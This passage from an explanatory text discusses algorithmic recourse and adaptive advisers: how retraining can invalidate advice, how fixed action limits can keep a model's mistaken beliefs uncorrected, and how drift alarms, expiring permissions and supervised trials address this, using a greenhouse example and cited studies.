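The same paper tests three kinds of recourse. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest profile that the model accepts. Causal recourse gives the easiest action that is likely to change the prediction, taking its side effects into account. Improvement-focused recourse gives the easiest action that is likely to make the person qualified.

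The researchers simulated five artificial populations and a sixth based on college records, where the model predicts first-year grades. Each population had one cause and one effect of the outcome. They then retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows the change in the followers' acceptance rate, in percentage points, from the original model to the retrained one. For causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, it shows the versions tailored to each individual.

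| Population | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden influences added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, hidden influences multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, hidden influences multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College records | −81 | −81 | 0 |

These drops are huge, but the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause. The two standard methods therefore recommended changing the effect, while the improvement-focused method recommended changing the cause. The results show how badly advice can fail when it targets effects, but not how often ordinary advice fails this way. No real student followed any of the advice. The zero in the last column was expected for the college population, because that population's equations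 meet the third condition above.

The fourth row is an exception. People who followed counterfactual explanations reached profiles where the share qualified fell by 16 points on average, but nearly all of them kept their places. This is because a shift in the data invalidates advice only if it pushes people below the threshold.

### Listing only causes as controllable

König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that can make a person better qualified. In a declared action set, this means assigning a zero to every variable that is an effect of the outcome, so that the adviser can't propose changing it. GitHub activity would therefore come off the list of controllable variables, while the degree would stay. An earlier section recommended the same for a bank balance. Applicants should care about this restriction too, because if the model is retrained, advice to change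 an effect may stop working before they have finished following it.

The declaration restricts only what the adviser recommends. The lender's model can still use effects to decide whom to reject, so the declaration can't prevent the failure in the degree example. Building the lender's model only from causes, the remedy for gaming described earlier, would prevent that failure but make the model somewhat less accurate.

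Lenders usually retrain more than once. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender that repeatedly refits its model as applicants respond to each version. For a given model, the size of the changes applicants make is proportional to a number κ. On a partly artificial loan dataset, the model never settled down when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On records of credit-card customers in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every κ tested. The paper's theory guarantees this only when κ is below about 0.00000001, so in practice it doesn't help a lender predict whether its own model will settle.

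Correcting the model in small steps instead of refitting it completely made the changes shrink steadily on both datasets. Similarly, if the app in the concert example moved only 10 drivers for each minute of difference between the roads, the number on each road would settle near 500 instead of swinging between 0 and 1,000. Allowed ranges should also help, because people who make smaller changes shift the data less, but Avasarala and colleagues did not test this.

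### Beliefs that no data can correct

Retraining works only if the right data arrive, and limits can prevent that. The greenhouse with the corrected model may still have the original rule that temperature may only rise. The adviser then recommends no change all summer, which is the best it can do. In autumn, each degree of warming adds 4 kg again, but the model still predicts a loss of 4 kg per degree, so the adviser keeps recommending no change. Since nobody warms the greenhouse, no record shows that the prediction is now wrong. Over 20 cool weeks, the grower misses out on 240 kg.

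If she had also allowed cooling, the adviser would have cooled the greenhouse by 3 °C in the first week of autumn and lost 12 kg, but the loss would have shown that the effect of temperature had changed.

*Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (Reiser, 2022) reports this problem in an adviser meant to help people find out what improves their mood. The adviser learns a causal graph from records, picks the variable that might help most, changes it and learns from the result. Reiser tested it on simulated data. In one run, the adviser had an arrow in its graph backwards and changed a useless variable ten times before it learned from the results that the variable had no effect and switched to the right one.

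The opposite mistake, ruling out a variable that matters, is permanent. If a few unlucky trials suggest that the best variable has no effect, the software stops changing it and so never collects the data that would show otherwise. Reiser describes this as a limitation but did not measure how often it happens. This risk may explain why the software did best with a setting that rarely ruled variables out, even though that setting also kept many useless ones.

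Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang (2021), in *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models*, give a case where the mistake is certain to last. A controller tries to keep a quantity x near zero using two controls whose true effects, B₁ and B₂, it doesn't know. The best setting for each control is

aᵢ = −p × Bᵢ × x,

where p is a positive number that depends on the time. The controller uses its estimates in place of the true effects. If it starts out with an estimate of zero for B₂, it sets the second control to zero, learns nothing about it, and keeps the estimate at zero for ever. More data on the first control makes no difference.

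Many learning programs are prone to this because they choose each action as if their current beliefs were final. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that such programs underestimate the value of information, so they have too little reason to try something just to learn from it.

Reiser suggests choosing which variable to change partly at random, so that the software occasionally retries one it has dismissed. But a zero in a declared action set rules out retrying that variable. The barred variable may still vary by itself, but records of that variation can mislead the adviser in the same way as the warm, sunny weeks did.

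### Retraining and drift alarms

Even when the right data arrive, retraining can be slow. Suppose the grower has two matching greenhouses and heats one of them each week, so that every week gives a new estimate of what a degree does. She has 40 cool weeks on record, at +4 kg per degree. If the model averages all its records, its estimate after n hot weeks is

(40 × 4 − 4n) / (40 + n),

which turns negative only after 41 hot weeks. The cooling plants described earlier also retrained on all their past data. A model that uses only the last eight weeks gets the sign right after five hot weeks, by which time the heated greenhouse has lost 60 kg. Its estimates are also more than twice as noisy as they would be with 40 weeks of data. If hot seasons return every year, it would be better to keep all the records and add outdoor temperature to the model.

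A drift alarm compares predictions with results and alerts someone when they differ by too much. If harvests vary by about 2 kg for unrelated reasons, the grower might set the alarm at 6 kg. The sudden hot season would set it off in the first week, when the forecast is wrong by 24 kg.

She can also detect gradual change by comparing results with a fixed model. Suppose the benefit of a degree falls by 0.25 kg each week. With 3 °C of warming, the fixed model's error grows by 0.75 kg a week and reaches 6 kg in week eight, when warming is still worth doing. If the software instead corrects the model every week and compares results only with the latest version, the error may never get near 6 kg, so nobody will have had a reason to review the limits even though the model is up to date.

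She can detect this by watching where the search stops. It is normal for an adviser to stay at the same upper limit for months. If it moves from the top of the temperature range to the bottom, the effect of temperature has probably changed sign, and she should review the permitted direction.

Alarms may detect a change late or not at all. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If nobody warms the greenhouse, an alarm can't detect that warming has become useful again, because there is no result to compare with the forecast.

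### Limits that expire

The grower could set an end date, such as 1 May, on her permission to raise the temperature. If she does nothing, the permitted change becomes zero on that date. The model then recommends no change in the hot season, even if nobody has noticed that it is wrong, and she avoids the weekly loss of 12 kg.

When the limits expire, permissions should end but prohibitions should stay in force. Otherwise, if the rule against cooling lapsed on 1 May because the grower was on holiday and hadn't renewed it, an adviser with a faulty model could start chilling the seedlings.

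Letting the permission expire loses some of the benefit and creates extra work. In a cold May, she forgoes 12 kg every week until she renews it. If she has dozens of limits to renew, she may start approving them without reading them. She could instead set a state-dependent limit, which ties the permission to a measurement. For example, if warming is allowed only when the average outdoor temperature over the past week was below 18 °C, she doesn't have to renew the permission in a cold spring.

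It also helps to record why each limit exists. A grower may rule out cooling because she has no cooling unit or because her seedlings can't tolerate cold. In the first case the rule should change when she buys a unit, and in the second when she plants something else. Without the recorded reason, a reviewer has to guess, and the most convenient argument will be the gain the adviser predicts from relaxing the rule.

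Recourse advice should have an end date too, because people may spend months following it. A lender could promise to accept anyone who completes a plan by a certain date, even if the lender has since retrained its model. Some of those loans would go unpaid, so the lender would have a reason to recommend only changes that make people better able to repay.

### Supervised trials

The remaining way to correct a belief about an action the adviser never takes is to try that action deliberately. In the hot season, the grower could warm one greenhouse by 1 °C for one week in every four. Over 16 weeks, the four trials would reduce her harvest by 16 kg in total. In autumn, a trial would show a gain of about 4 kg instead of a loss, and acting on that result could give her most of the 240 kg she would otherwise miss. Because harvests vary by 2 kg in each greenhouse, a single trial would mistake a gain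 for a loss, or a loss for a gain, about one time in thirteen, so she should repeat it before relying on the result.

Her declaration covers warming but not cooling, and the corrected model's prediction for cooling deserves some suspicion because the model's data come entirely from weeks with added heat. If yields are highest at the present temperature, warming and cooling both reduce them, and the 12 kg gain in the earlier table would not occur. A trial of cooling therefore needs separate permission, for perhaps 1 °C in one greenhouse for one week, with someone there to stop it. The adviser should not be able to grant or extend that permission.

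Some evidence suggests that deliberate trials improve results enough to justify the time they take. Reiser's software spent part of its time on experiments and still did better than a version that ignored the results of its interventions. It chose the best variable 60.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the other version, and its average shortfall from the best possible result was 1.0 instead of 1.2. These improvements are modest and were measured only in simulations.

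Szpruch and colleagues schedule separate rounds for exploration and prove that, over N rounds, the total performance lost to learning grows roughly in line with √N. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true effects never change, which lets the controller explore less and less often. A grower whose greenhouse changes with the seasons can't reduce her trials in the same way.

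### Falling back to no recommendation

Making no recommendation after an alarm can be harmful, because it leaves the adviser's last change in place. If the adviser has already raised the thermostat by 3 °C, leaving it there for another week means losing another 12 kg. A fallback for drift should therefore name a setting that someone has chosen for the current season, such as 21 °C in summer. Keeping the last permitted setting, as suggested earlier, works when the software fails, but not when that setting has become harmful.

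Stopping recommendations can harm people, because a refused applicant who gets no advice may follow worse advice from someone else. It also means no new data is collected, so the adviser can stay wrong indefinitely. Whoever switches it off should schedule a trial and say what result would be good enough to switch it back on.
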